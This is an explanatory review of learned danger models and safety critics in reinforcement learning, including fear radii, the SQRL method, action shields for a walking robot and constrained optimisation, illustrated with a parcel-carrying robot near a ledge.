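# Learned danger models and safety critics for rare catastrophes, from reinforcement learning to language-model agents

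## Rare catastrophes and the idea of a learned danger estimate

A danger model is a learned function that estimates how likely an agent's current state or next action is to lead to a catastrophe. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that a good agent should almost never reach it, and that people can recognise at least after it happens, such as a robot falling off a platform or a car hitting a pedestrian. Trial and error works poorly for such events because the agent rarely encounters them and each one does serious harm. Researchers build danger models to get more warning from the few failures they have.

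### A robot near a ledge

The example here is a small robot that carries parcels along a raised platform with a ledge at one end. Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here means its position and speed. Its *actions* are speeding up, braking and turning back. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that is +1 for a delivered parcel, −100 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time.

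Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a fall 50 steps away adds about −60 to the sum the robot tries to maximise, and a fall 500 steps away counts for less than a single parcel.

Many methods learn a *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects its estimate after every step:

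Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and "max" selects the best action a′ available there. Each update moves the estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. In anything larger than a toy problem, a neural network computes the Q-function, and the agent trains it on a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps. *Map-based Experience Replay* (2023) describes each record as holding a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Once the buffer is full, new records usually replace the oldest ones.

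The same terms apply to software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, a system that produces text, pursues a goal over many steps. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the surrounding software carries out, such as running a command, changing a database or sending an email. The state is the conversation so far and the condition of the files and accounts the agent can access. The equivalent of the ledge might be a command that deletes the only copy of a customer database.

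### Why one large penalty teaches slowly

The obvious way to teach the robot about the ledge is the −100 penalty. Its first limit is that, whatever the size of the penalty, an agent without a model of its surroundings avoids a bad action only after trying it or a similar one (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, *Trial without Error*, 2017).

If the robot falls once in 10,000 steps, the other 9,999 records contain no fall. Frank, Mannor and Precup, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, argue that ordinary algorithms are likely to converge slowly when rare, significant events occur only at their natural rate. The events they study happen regardless of what the agent does. Falls that a robot can avoid are harder to learn about in one respect, because they become rarer as the robot improves.

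The penalty must also spread back to earlier steps. Suppose oil near the ledge makes the robot slide for its last three steps before falling, and it can do nothing to stop. All estimates start at zero and α is 0.1. The first fall lowers the value of the last step to −10. The second lowers the value of the step before it to about −1. The third lowers the value of the step where the slide began to about −0.1, a thousandth of the penalty. Only then could a warning reach the decision to drive onto the oil. If the robot has several useless actions on the oil, this takes even longer, because the update uses the best next value and every untried action still has a value of zero.

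*RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, proves more generally that the estimate for an action i steps before the end of an episode cannot change before the i-th episode, and that the correction shrinks exponentially with the delay. Eligibility traces, a common remedy, carry part of a reward back over many steps at once, but the correction still shrinks exponentially.

It is less clear that delay is the main cause. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a simple mathematical model of an agent that learns to reach a target. When only a small region around the target paid a reward, learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions. Adding time steps before the reward did not cause that slowdown, but added a comparatively short phase in which the agent straightened its path. However, their agent adjusts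 every action using the episode's total reward, so reward information doesn't have to pass back from step to step as it does in Q-learning. Their agent also learns to reach a target, whereas the robot must learn to avoid one. Rarity probably slows both kinds of learner, and delay probably further slows those that pass reward information back one step at a time.

A replay buffer eases the problem because the agent can train on one recorded fall repeatedly, as long as the record stays in the buffer.

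### Forgetting the ledge

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on one thing makes it suddenly lose something else it had learned. ("Catastrophic" describes the loss here, not a fall.) A network uses the same weights for all states, so an update made for the middle of the platform can also change the values at the ledge. A lookup table doesn't have this problem because it keeps a separate entry for each state.

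This is a problem for rare failures because once the agent learns to avoid the ledge, it stops falling and the old falls leave the buffer. The training data then has nothing to keep the estimated values near the ledge low. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed this with a simple game. A player on a hill moves left or right, earns more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes too far. A Q-learner with a neural network soon found a good policy, but with further training it came to always move right, over the edge.

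Saunders and colleagues ran a more direct test in the video game Pong, where they defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. They set the penalty above the most an agent could earn in a whole episode, so that a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agents still kept causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers had a separate program block and penalise an agent's catastrophic moves, and counted how often the agent tried one. It made 0.012 attempts per episode. Removing random exploration, by making the agent always choose the action it rated highest, did not help, and the rate was 0.079. With learning switched off but exploration left on, the rate was 0.003, and with both off it was zero. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Random exploration therefore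 explains some of the attempts, but continued learning explains most of them.

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) showed the buffer's role in this, though with parking skills rather than failures. They trained agents on four kinds of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. An agent that kept no old experience lost the first skill as soon as the task changed. An agent with a buffer of a million records kept that skill until about step 1.25 million, 250,000 steps after new data began displacing the old.

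Two studies found little benefit from saving an agent's failures and replaying them. Lipton and colleagues sampled catastrophic states more often and saw no improvement over the plain learner. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes a navigating agent that still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. Restarting it from situations that had ended badly made it more cautious but did not raise its average reward. Two negative results are not conclusive, but they suggest that remembering the catastrophe is not enough and that the agent also needs to learn about what leads up to it.

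### The point of no return

A car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead, the collision has not happened yet, but braking can no longer prevent it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a similar car to explain an *irrecoverable state*, which is not yet a catastrophe but from which every sequence of actions leads to one.

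Lipton and colleagues define a *danger state* as any state from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. At 40 metres the car can still stop, though it may already count as in danger. At 20 metres it is in danger and can no longer stop in time. The number of steps that counts as "a few" therefore matters a good deal. If the driver makes ten decisions a second, five steps at this speed cover 10 metres, so the crash is already unavoidable from every state in a five-step danger zone. A warning there comes too late to save that car and is useful only for learning what to do earlier.

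A state can have a high reward even when damage can no longer be avoided. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes a simplified gas turbine that earns more with more fuel but also hums, and heavy humming damages it. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, and fuel can fall by only 0.05 per step. When fuel is at 0.9 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.2, well above the damage threshold of −1. But even if the operator cuts fuel as fast as possible, humming climbs to 1.7, 2.7, 4.1 and so on, and the reward falls below −1 at the sixth step. Damage is unavoidable because cutting fuel more slowly would only increase the humming.

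Hans and colleagues call such states "supercritical", but they apply a stricter standard of safety than Thomas and colleagues do. They count a state as supercritical if no policy can *guarantee* safety from it. The two definitions agree when outcomes are deterministic but can differ when chance is involved. For example, a state with an unavoidable one-in-a-million risk of disaster is supercritical even though disaster is not inevitable.

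The distance between the point of no return and the catastrophe also determines how large a penalty has to be. Thomas and colleagues treat a catastrophe as a state that the agent never leaves and that costs it C at every step. For the best policy always to prefer a safe action, it is enough that C exceeds

(r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards and H is the longest possible gap, in steps, between entering an irrecoverable state and the catastrophe. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a gap of ten steps needs a C of just over 0.1, and a gap of 500 steps needs about 151. A penalty that is ample for a ledge can be far too small for a slow leak.

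### Spreading the penalty over the states before it

The central idea is to train a separate model to recognise the steps that lead to a failure, rather than rely only on one large penalty when the failure happens. After the robot falls, that model might put the danger at 0.9 on the oil, 0.4 just before it and 0.02 in the middle of the platform. The robot then gets a graded signal every time it approaches the ledge, even when it doesn't fall. Because catastrophes are rare, the set of states that preceded them stays small, so the designer can keep it permanently while the replay buffer discards old ordinary experience.

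There are two common ways to train a danger model. A fear model is a classifier trained to recognize states that occur within a fixed number of steps before a catastrophe. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of future failure after a given action, and is trained with an update much like the one used to learn Q-values.

The estimate then has two uses. As a *danger penalty*, it is subtracted from the reward, so the agent receives r − λF, where F is the estimated danger and λ is its weight. As an *action filter*, it leaves the reward unchanged and blocks any action whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold. A safer action then replaces the blocked one, or a recovery policy, a separate policy for returning to safety, takes control. The penalty works only through learning, so its protection depends on how well the agent has learned. A filter still works when the policy has drifted,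 which is why Saunders and colleagues could report no catastrophes in Pong even though the agent kept attempting them. But a filter doesn't block a dangerous action if the model's danger estimate is too low.

The second use dates back at least to the turbine work of Hans and colleagues, who paired a learned safety function with a backup policy. The safety function estimates the lowest single reward the agent would receive if it took an action and then followed the backup policy. When the agent reaches an unfamiliar state and cannot pick a safe action, the backup policy takes over and returns it to familiar states. The backup policy can be an existing controller, or the agent can learn one with a Bellman equation, the kind of recursion behind the Q-learning update, that maximises the lowest future reward instead of the sum. In two experiments the simulated turbine never suffered damage, and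 the data were enough to find a policy that matched the best possible average reward, 1.166. One backup policy, learned from only 324 example steps, made the agent reject safe actions too early, so it explored less. The turbine has only two variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left open how to handle systems with many variables and how to estimate the safety function's errors.

### Limits on expected cost

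Most later work instead states the goal as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps harm out of the reward and records it as a separate *cost*. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this framework to Altman's work of 1999. For the robot, the cost might be 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gu, Yang and colleagues, describes the task as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a bound d. The designer therefore chooses a tolerable rate of falls instead of deciding how many parcels a fall is worth.

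The usual way to solve it is a Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ (expected cost − d)

while a second process adjusts λ, raising it when cost runs above the bound and lowering it, never past zero, when cost runs below. In practice, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, this means training an ordinary agent on reward minus λ times cost and updating λ alongside. The result is a penalty again, with a weight that adjusts itself, and in the limit of infinite data the method converges to the best policy that respects the bound.

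Data on catastrophes is scarce. Suppose the robot falls on average once in 1,000 episodes, the bound is one fall in 2,000, and the method updates λ after every 50 episodes. About 95 per cent of those batches contain no fall, and each of these lowers λ, the penalty for falling, even though the robot falls twice as often as it should. A danger model can estimate the risk in batches without a fall, provided that the probabilities it learned from the same few falls are sound. Meeting the bound does not rule out disaster either, because the bound limits only the average rate of falls, and a robot that meets it can still fall in any episode. Gu and colleagues warn that setting the bound to zero, the obvious remedy, can ruin performance on the task.

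## Training a classifier to recognise states close to catastrophe

To train a fear model, a designer needs little more than a person or an automatic check that can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. The designer then labels earlier states by counting back from that moment. Lipton and colleagues proposed this method in 2016 under the name *intrinsic fear* and revised it in 2018. They trained the fear model alongside an ordinary Q-learning agent and used the model's output as a danger penalty.

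### How intrinsic fear works

The designer first chooses a *fear radius*, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot falls at the end of a 200-step episode and the radius is 20. The last 20 states go onto a list of danger states and the first 180 onto a list of safe states. If the robot falls before step 20, every state in the episode goes onto the danger list. Both lists are separate from the replay buffer, so old falls stay available.

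After every step, the agent updates its Q-function once and its fear model once. The fear model trains on a small batch, with half the states drawn from the danger list and labelled 1, and half drawn from the safe list and labelled 0. Without this fixed mix, a robot that falls once in 10,000 steps would supply only 20 danger states for every 9,980 safe ones, and a classifier that called everything safe would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. However, scores learned from a half-and-half mix overestimate the real probability of a fall, so they need correcting before they can be used as probabilities.

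The fear model's output, F(s), lies between 0 and 1. The agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

instead of towards the usual target without the last term. (Lipton and colleagues print the formula without γ, though they include it when they describe ordinary Q-learning.) When a step ends in a catastrophe, there is no next value to add and the target is simply r − λ.

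Suppose the robot is about to drive onto the oil. The reward is 0, the best next value is 5, λ is 10 and the fear model scores the next state at 0.4. The resulting penalty of 4 lowers the target from 4.95 to 0.95. The penalty applies directly to the decision to drive onto the oil, so it doesn't have to propagate back from the ledge through repeated value updates.

The penalty also has to be phased in, so its weight λ rises linearly from zero to its full value over a set number of steps. Untrained agents fail so quickly that whole episodes can fit inside the fear radius. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, early episodes all lasted fewer than 20 steps, so a radius of 20 put every state on the danger list and training diverged. By the time a slowly rising λ is large, the agent survives longer and the safe list has filled up.

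One remaining weakness of the 2016 procedure is that it adds states to either list only when an episode ends in a catastrophe. Once the robot becomes competent, it may visit parts of the platform that it never reached in its clumsy early episodes. Those states never appear as safe examples, so the classifier has to extrapolate to them.

### Results on two toy problems and three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues first tested the method on the hill game described earlier, which they call Adventure Seeker. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1. Each move shifts it by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size, and the reward at each step equals the position. They set the fear radius to 5 and raised λ to its full value of 40 over the first 1,000 moves.

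The standard Q-learner kept falling at a constant rate however long it trained, while every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. The researchers also tested a variant of the standard agent that learns the value of the policy it follows, in case the falls came from Q-learning estimating the value of a different, ideal policy. That variant did not solve the problem.

A radius of 5 suits this game because the player can escape at the last moment. Five moves cover about a twentieth of the hill. Even one move from the top edge, a player who turns back has about a 98 per cent chance of staying on. The player can therefore still escape from nearly every state that the fear model learns to flag.

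Mistakes are harder to recover from in Cart-Pole, because a pole that has tipped far enough will fall whatever the cart does. A standard Q-learner typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents with intrinsic fear had only a few hundred catastrophes over millions of steps, while others did badly. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before each failure, when it was too late to prevent it. In the successful runs, the model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which Lipton and colleagues suspect provided a richer signal.

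They therefore lengthened the radius to 20 and phased λ in over a million steps. The longer radius helps partly because similar states can get different labels. A slightly tilted pole might fall 15 steps later in one episode and 60 steps later in another, so it is labelled dangerous in the first and safe in the second. The classifier learns to give such states a score in between, which lets the agent tell mild danger from severe danger. On both toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear had far fewer catastrophes than the same agents without it. Replaying failures more often had not produced such a reduction.

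The revised paper adds three Atari games, with a radius of 5, a λ of 0.5 and each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward in all three, but the gains were not all gains in safety:

- In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not hit them, the agents clearly improved on the standard Q-learner.
- In Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. The standard agent never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned quickly. Here the fear model's main contribution may have been to supply feedback in a game that otherwise gives almost none.
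- In Seaquest, where a diver shoots fish and must surface for air, the agents earned much more reward but died about as often. They seem to have died less at first, and later accepted more deaths in exchange for points.

The Seaquest result is the most useful of these for anyone hoping to prevent catastrophes. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is only half a unit of reward per step even when the classifier is certain of danger, so an agent that can gain more than that by taking risks has a reason to do so. Whether a fear model reduces catastrophes therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the classifier. The revised paper also contains theorems about how the penalty affects the best policy, which bear on how to set λ. The experiments were small, using networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, and they are better evidence that the idea can work than of how well it works on hard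 problems.

### Choosing the fear radius

The radius has to include states far enough before the point of no return that the agent still has time to act. That point is hard to find because the number of steps to a catastrophe depends on what the agent does.

The car from the previous section travels at 20 metres per second, makes ten decisions a second and needs 25 metres to stop. A driver who never brakes covers the last 24 metres in 12 steps. A driver who brakes hard at 24 metres, one metre too late, takes 20 steps and hits the pedestrian at 4 metres per second. Neither driver could have avoided the collision from 24 metres, but with a radius of 15 steps, that state is labelled dangerous in the first driver's record and safe in the second's. A designer should therefore check the radius against the slowest failures on record, and check it again as the agent improves, since a better agent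 may fail more slowly.

To check whether the radius is too small, the designer can take failures that the model did not train on and plot the danger score against the number of steps remaining. If the score stays near zero and then jumps in the last few steps, as it did in the bad Cart-Pole runs, the model is flagging states only when it is too late to avoid failure. The classifier's accuracy will not reveal this problem, because a model can predict badly chosen labels perfectly.

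If the radius is too large, the robot gets high danger scores even in the middle of the platform and throughout successful episodes. The penalty then no longer favours one direction over another, and it can even encourage failure. Suppose the fear model scored every state on the hill at 1, with λ at 40. The player would receive a reward of at most 1 and a penalty of 40 on each step, for a net loss of at least 39 per step until it falls. Since falling ends the losses, the best policy would be to fall as soon as possible.

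Predicting the number of steps to an unsafe state avoids the need to choose a single radius. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) labelled each state with the number of steps until the agent next reached an unsafe state, up to a maximum horizon. Their network divides the horizon into short ranges, such as four steps each, and predicts a probability for each range. These probabilities distinguish a 30 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state within four steps from the same chance 30 steps later, which a yes-or-no label cannot do. They gave the policy these probabilities as extra input, without subtracting a penalty from the reward.

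In a driving simulator, longer horizons improved results up to about 50 steps, after which performance levelled off and then fell slightly. Narrow ranges worked better than wide ones. Mani and colleagues used a horizon of 40 steps for most tasks and 80 for two navigation tasks. These figures may not transfer to a danger penalty, because a policy can learn to ignore an uninformative input, but an uninformative penalty still reduces its reward.

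They also disagree with Lipton and colleagues about old data. They discard the oldest records when their buffer fills up, because a count of steps to failure depends on the policy that produced it, and an old policy may have little in common with the current one, as the example of the two drivers shows. But discarding old failures brings back the forgetting that the danger list was meant to prevent, and when catastrophes are rare, keeping a slightly outdated failure seems better than having none.

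Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, compared ways of labelling failures in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The failures were botched tasks, such as missed grasps. One scheme labelled a fixed window before the failure as dangerous, much like a fear radius. Another labelled every step before the failure, and two more also included the steps after it. On a benchmark of 218 simulated tasks, labelling every step before the failure and none after it detected the most failures in advance.

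This amounts to an unlimited fear radius, which seems to contradict the warning about large ones. The safe examples probably explain the difference. Podolinsky and colleagues took them from successful episodes, so an ordinary opening movement appears under both labels and gets a middling score. Their detector also raises an alarm only when the score crosses a threshold, so moderately raised scores do no harm, whereas a danger penalty would count them against the agent. Early detection was still difficult. On skills missing from the training data, the detector caught 39 per cent of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the strongest learned alternative.

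For some problems, no choice of radius works well. Lipton and colleagues assume that a sensible policy can avoid coming within a few steps of a catastrophe, and they warn that the method may fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state. Their example of a robot barber, which receives more reward for a closer shave, also fits the assumption poorly. The best shave keeps the blade a moment away from a cut, so a fear model would penalise the behaviour that the customer wants.

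### A fear model for a four-legged robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) applies much of the 2016 method to a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged walking robot. Ju, Peters and Arenz call their model a safety critic, but it is a fear model in the sense used here because it learns from labels counted back from failures, not from a Bellman equation. Their method keeps the separate stores of safe and dangerous states and the fixed mix in every training batch, but it uses several classifiers instead of one and corrects the robot's actions instead of its reward.

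A state counts as unsafe if the robot falls within the next H steps. *Receding horizon* means that this window moves forward with the robot. The cutoff is less abrupt than in intrinsic fear, because an unsafe example n steps before a fall has a weight of 0.95ⁿ in training. The weight is about 0.77 five steps before the fall and about 0.28 at 25 steps. Earlier states get less weight because they may have been harmless, whereas a state just before a fall almost certainly contributed to it.

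Each training batch contains 20 per cent safe states and 80 per cent unsafe ones, compared with an even split in the original intrinsic fear method. Like that method, Ju and colleagues' keeps falls in a separate store to guard against the model forgetting them. They also penalise the model when its safety score drops sharply during safe stretches, rises on the way to a fall, or changes a lot after a tiny change in its input.

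They train five such models from different starting points and average the lowest 40 per cent of the predictions, which here means the lowest two. If the predicted chances of staying upright are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the plain average is 0.75 but the cautious estimate is 0.5. Predictions from models trained on the same data tend to differ most in unfamiliar situations, so the cautious estimate falls further below the plain average where there is little training data.

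The robot uses the estimate through an *action shield*, a kind of action filter that adjusts a risky action instead of rejecting it. The model takes the proposed action as an input, so the shield can compute which small change to the action would raise predicted safety fastest. It then makes the smallest change that keeps predicted safety from dropping too quickly. If u₀ is the proposed action, a is the direction of fastest improvement and c is the level that the action must reach, the corrected action is

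u = u₀ + a · max(0, c − a·u₀) / (‖a‖² + σ²/1000)

When the proposed action is already good enough, the "max" term is zero and the shield does not change the action. σ is the disagreement among the five models. A larger σ makes the correction smaller, because Ju and colleagues relax the shield's requirement when the models' predictions are uncertain. Disagreement therefore makes the robot's danger estimate more cautious but its response weaker. During training, the policy also receives a small penalty for the gap between its proposed actions and the corrected ones, so it learns to need fewer corrections.

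Working entirely in simulation, Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with either random errors in its actions or shoves twice as strong as those in training. With frequent action errors, a controller trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fell in almost every episode, while the shielded robot completed a large fraction of its episodes. Shoves affected all the controllers more gradually, and the shielded robot again fell least. It also did better than a robot with a learned safety check that looked only one step ahead.

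A comparison with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots, says more about the labels. SafeFall treats the first two-thirds of an episode as safe and only the last tenth of a second as unsafe. At 50 steps per second, that is a fear radius of five. Ju and colleagues tested both predictors on robots that were being shoved:

| | New model, flat | SafeFall, flat | New model, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
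|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall (steps) | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |
| Unsafe episodes judged safe | 8% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Safe episodes judged unsafe | 7% | 2% | 6% | 1% |

On flat ground the new model gave 0.6 seconds of warning, against 0.24 for SafeFall. SafeFall's scores tended to change abruptly just before a fall, the same pattern that Lipton and colleagues saw in the bad Cart-Pole runs. The new model missed fewer falls but raised about four times as many false alarms. These error rates may be unreliable, since errors this rare are hard to reconcile with the accuracies of about 60 per cent that Ju and colleagues also report for both predictors. The longer warning seemed to help in use. The robots coped about equally well with action errors whichever predictor guided the shield, but they coped better with shoves when it was the new model, especially on uneven ground.

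Ju and colleagues also compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. One step was too short for strong disturbances. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall, but their list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value produced the other results. At 50 steps the model was harder to train and overestimated danger on unfamiliar ground. The shield then intervened so often that the robot earned less reward, and in some conditions the robot fell more often than with 25 steps.

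## Training a critic to estimate the probability of future failure

A safety critic estimates the danger of an action from the danger of the next action, so its estimate falls gradually with distance from the catastrophe. Unlike a fear model, it doesn't need a radius, which is hard to choose well. Both methods need catastrophes to be identified only after they happen.

### The Bellman equation for danger

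Let I(s) be 1 if state s is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let every episode end at its first catastrophe. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the danger D of taking action a in state s as

D(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[D(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and E averages over the randomness in both. The *safety discount* γ_safe is a number between 0 and 1, separate from the discount on rewards. In a catastrophe, the second term vanishes and the danger is 1. Otherwise, the danger is γ_safe times the average danger one step later. Unlike the Q-learning update, the equation has no "max", because it describes what the policy will do rather than the best it could do.

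Suppose the delivery robot passes through four states on its way to the ledge: middle, approach, oil and fallen. Driving on moves it one state along. On the oil it falls with probability 0.8, and otherwise it regains its grip and the episode ends safely. With γ_safe = 0.7, the dangers follow by working backwards:

- Fallen: 1
- Oil: 0.7 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.56
- Approach, driving on: 0.7 × 0.56 ≈ 0.39
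- Middle, driving on: 0.7 × 0.39 ≈ 0.27

The actual probability of falling is 0.8 from each of the three states before the fall. The discounted score therefore combines how likely a fall is with how soon it would come. A score of 0.27 could also result from a 39 per cent chance of falling on the next step.

A catastrophe that is certain to happen in n steps scores γ_safeⁿ, where γ_safe is the discount. If the agent blocks actions that score above 0.1, a discount of 0.7 gives six steps of warning and a discount of 0.99 gives 229. The driver who brakes one metre too late, and hits the pedestrian 20 steps later, scores 0.0008 with the lower discount and 0.82 with the higher one. The designer still has to choose how early the warning comes, but now sets it with the discount and the threshold together.

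Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, show how much this choice matters for agents that learn only from recorded data. They scored each recorded step by how soon a violation followed, with a discount of 0.95, and treated steps above a cutoff as unsafe. Lowering the cutoff lengthened the warning. In their results, a cost below 1 is within the permitted limit:

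| Steps of warning | Car driving in a circle: reward, cost | Robot seeking a goal: reward, cost | Four-legged runner: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03, 2.40 | 0.97, 4.50 | 1.21, 2.66 |
| 6 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.83, 1.13 | 0.89, 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.67, 0.02 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.83, 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.62, 0.00 | 0.31, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.00 |

With one step of warning, every agent exceeded twice the limit. Six steps were enough for the car, but the other two agents needed 14. Those two lost more than half their reward when the warning increased from 14 to 24 steps.

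### What bootstrapping gains and how it spreads errors

To train the critic, the agent picks a recorded step, computes the right-hand side of the equation with a slowly updated copy of the critic, and moves D(s, a) towards the result. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

The critic's main advantage is that it combines information from separate episodes. Suppose the robot drives onto the oil and regains its grip. A classifier that labels states by what happened next would count the whole episode as safe. The critic instead sets the danger of the approach to 0.7 times its estimate of the danger of the oil, which it has learned from every visit to the oil, including those that ended in a fall. The robot therefore learns to avoid the oil even from episodes in which it doesn't fall, and each rare fall informs the danger estimates for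 every episode that passes through the same states.

Bootstrapping also means that data from an old policy can help evaluate a new one. Step counts like those of Mani and colleagues go out of date as the policy changes, but a bootstrapped critic needs only single steps to learn from, and the current policy can supply the next action a′.

The drawback is that errors travel backwards too. If the critic scores the oil at 0.1 instead of 0.56, the approach gets 0.07 and the middle 0.05, even if the critic fits its targets perfectly. With a fear model, a wrong score at the oil doesn't change the labels of earlier states. Correct warnings also travel slowly, for the same reason that a penalty does in Q-learning, whereas a fear model with a radius of 20 needs only one fall to label all 20 states leading up to it.

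These errors lead the critic to underestimate danger when the agent chooses the action with the lowest estimate. Suppose ten actions each have a true danger of 0.2, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The lowest estimate will be 0.1 unless all ten are too high, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The agent will therefore almost always choose an underestimated action, and the training target for the previous step will then use 0.1 instead of 0.2.

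Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that such errors do more harm in a safety estimate than in a reward estimate. A reward critic with inaccurate values can still lead to the right choice if it ranks the actions correctly, but a danger estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so one that is too low everywhere lets unsafe actions through. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as a key cause of safety violations during training. Its method stores the unsafe states that the agent has visited, similar to a fear model's danger list, and adds an extra cost to states near them.

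### Whose future the critic predicts

The danger of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Suppose the robot has to enter the approach to collect parcels, and can turn back from there safely. A careful policy drives on to the oil 5 per cent of the time and an untrained one 90 per cent of the time. Moving from the middle to the approach then has a danger of 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.39 ≈ 0.01 under the careful policy and 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.39 ≈ 0.25 under the untrained one. With a threshold of 0.1, a critic that has learned the danger under the untrained policy would stop the careful policy from collecting any parcels.

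Srinivasan and colleagues warn that this happens if a critic learns from everything the agent did during training. Early policies act almost at random, so a reckless action tends to follow even a cautious one. But the critic also needs examples of danger, which careful policies rarely produce.

SQRL (short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning") trains the critic under the policy that the critic itself constrains. This constrained policy gives zero probability to any action whose estimated danger exceeds the threshold ε, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. A cautious action gets a low danger estimate because the constraint also applies to the actions that follow it.

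SQRL has two phases. *Pre-training* takes place where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and repeats three steps:

1. The agent explores without the filter and trains an ordinary policy on all its experience. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied behaviour as well as reward.
2. It runs several complete episodes with the filter on, favouring actions just below the threshold so that the critic learns where the boundary lies.
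3. It trains the critic on these recent, filtered episodes, which it keeps in a small separate buffer.

Srinivasan and colleagues depart from the theory in one respect. They draw the next action a′ in the critic's target from the unfiltered policy, because the early critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. The critic therefore learned from states that the filtered policy had reached, but predicted what would happen if the filter were then switched off. This probably made it somewhat too cautious, although much less so than a critic trained on the actions of policies that had long been replaced.

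In *fine-tuning*, the agent learns a new and usually harder task with the filter on from the start. It draws several candidate actions, discards those above the danger threshold and samples from the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. Recovery RL, a related method, would instead hand control to a separate recovery policy. SQRL also adds a danger penalty, with a weight that adjusts automatically, so that the policy learns to propose actions the filter will allow.

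Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems, with a default threshold of 0.1 and a safety discount of 0.7:

- **Navigation.** An agent whose movements are partly random had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a longer way round. SQRL fell in about 1 per cent of cases while learning. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe on the way there.
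- **Walking.** A four-legged Minitaur robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time during fine-tuning, and an agent trained with plain SAC fell about three times as often.
- **Handling a cube.** A five-fingered hand learned to give a cube a quarter turn and then had to turn it an eighth further. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but plain SAC did the task better.

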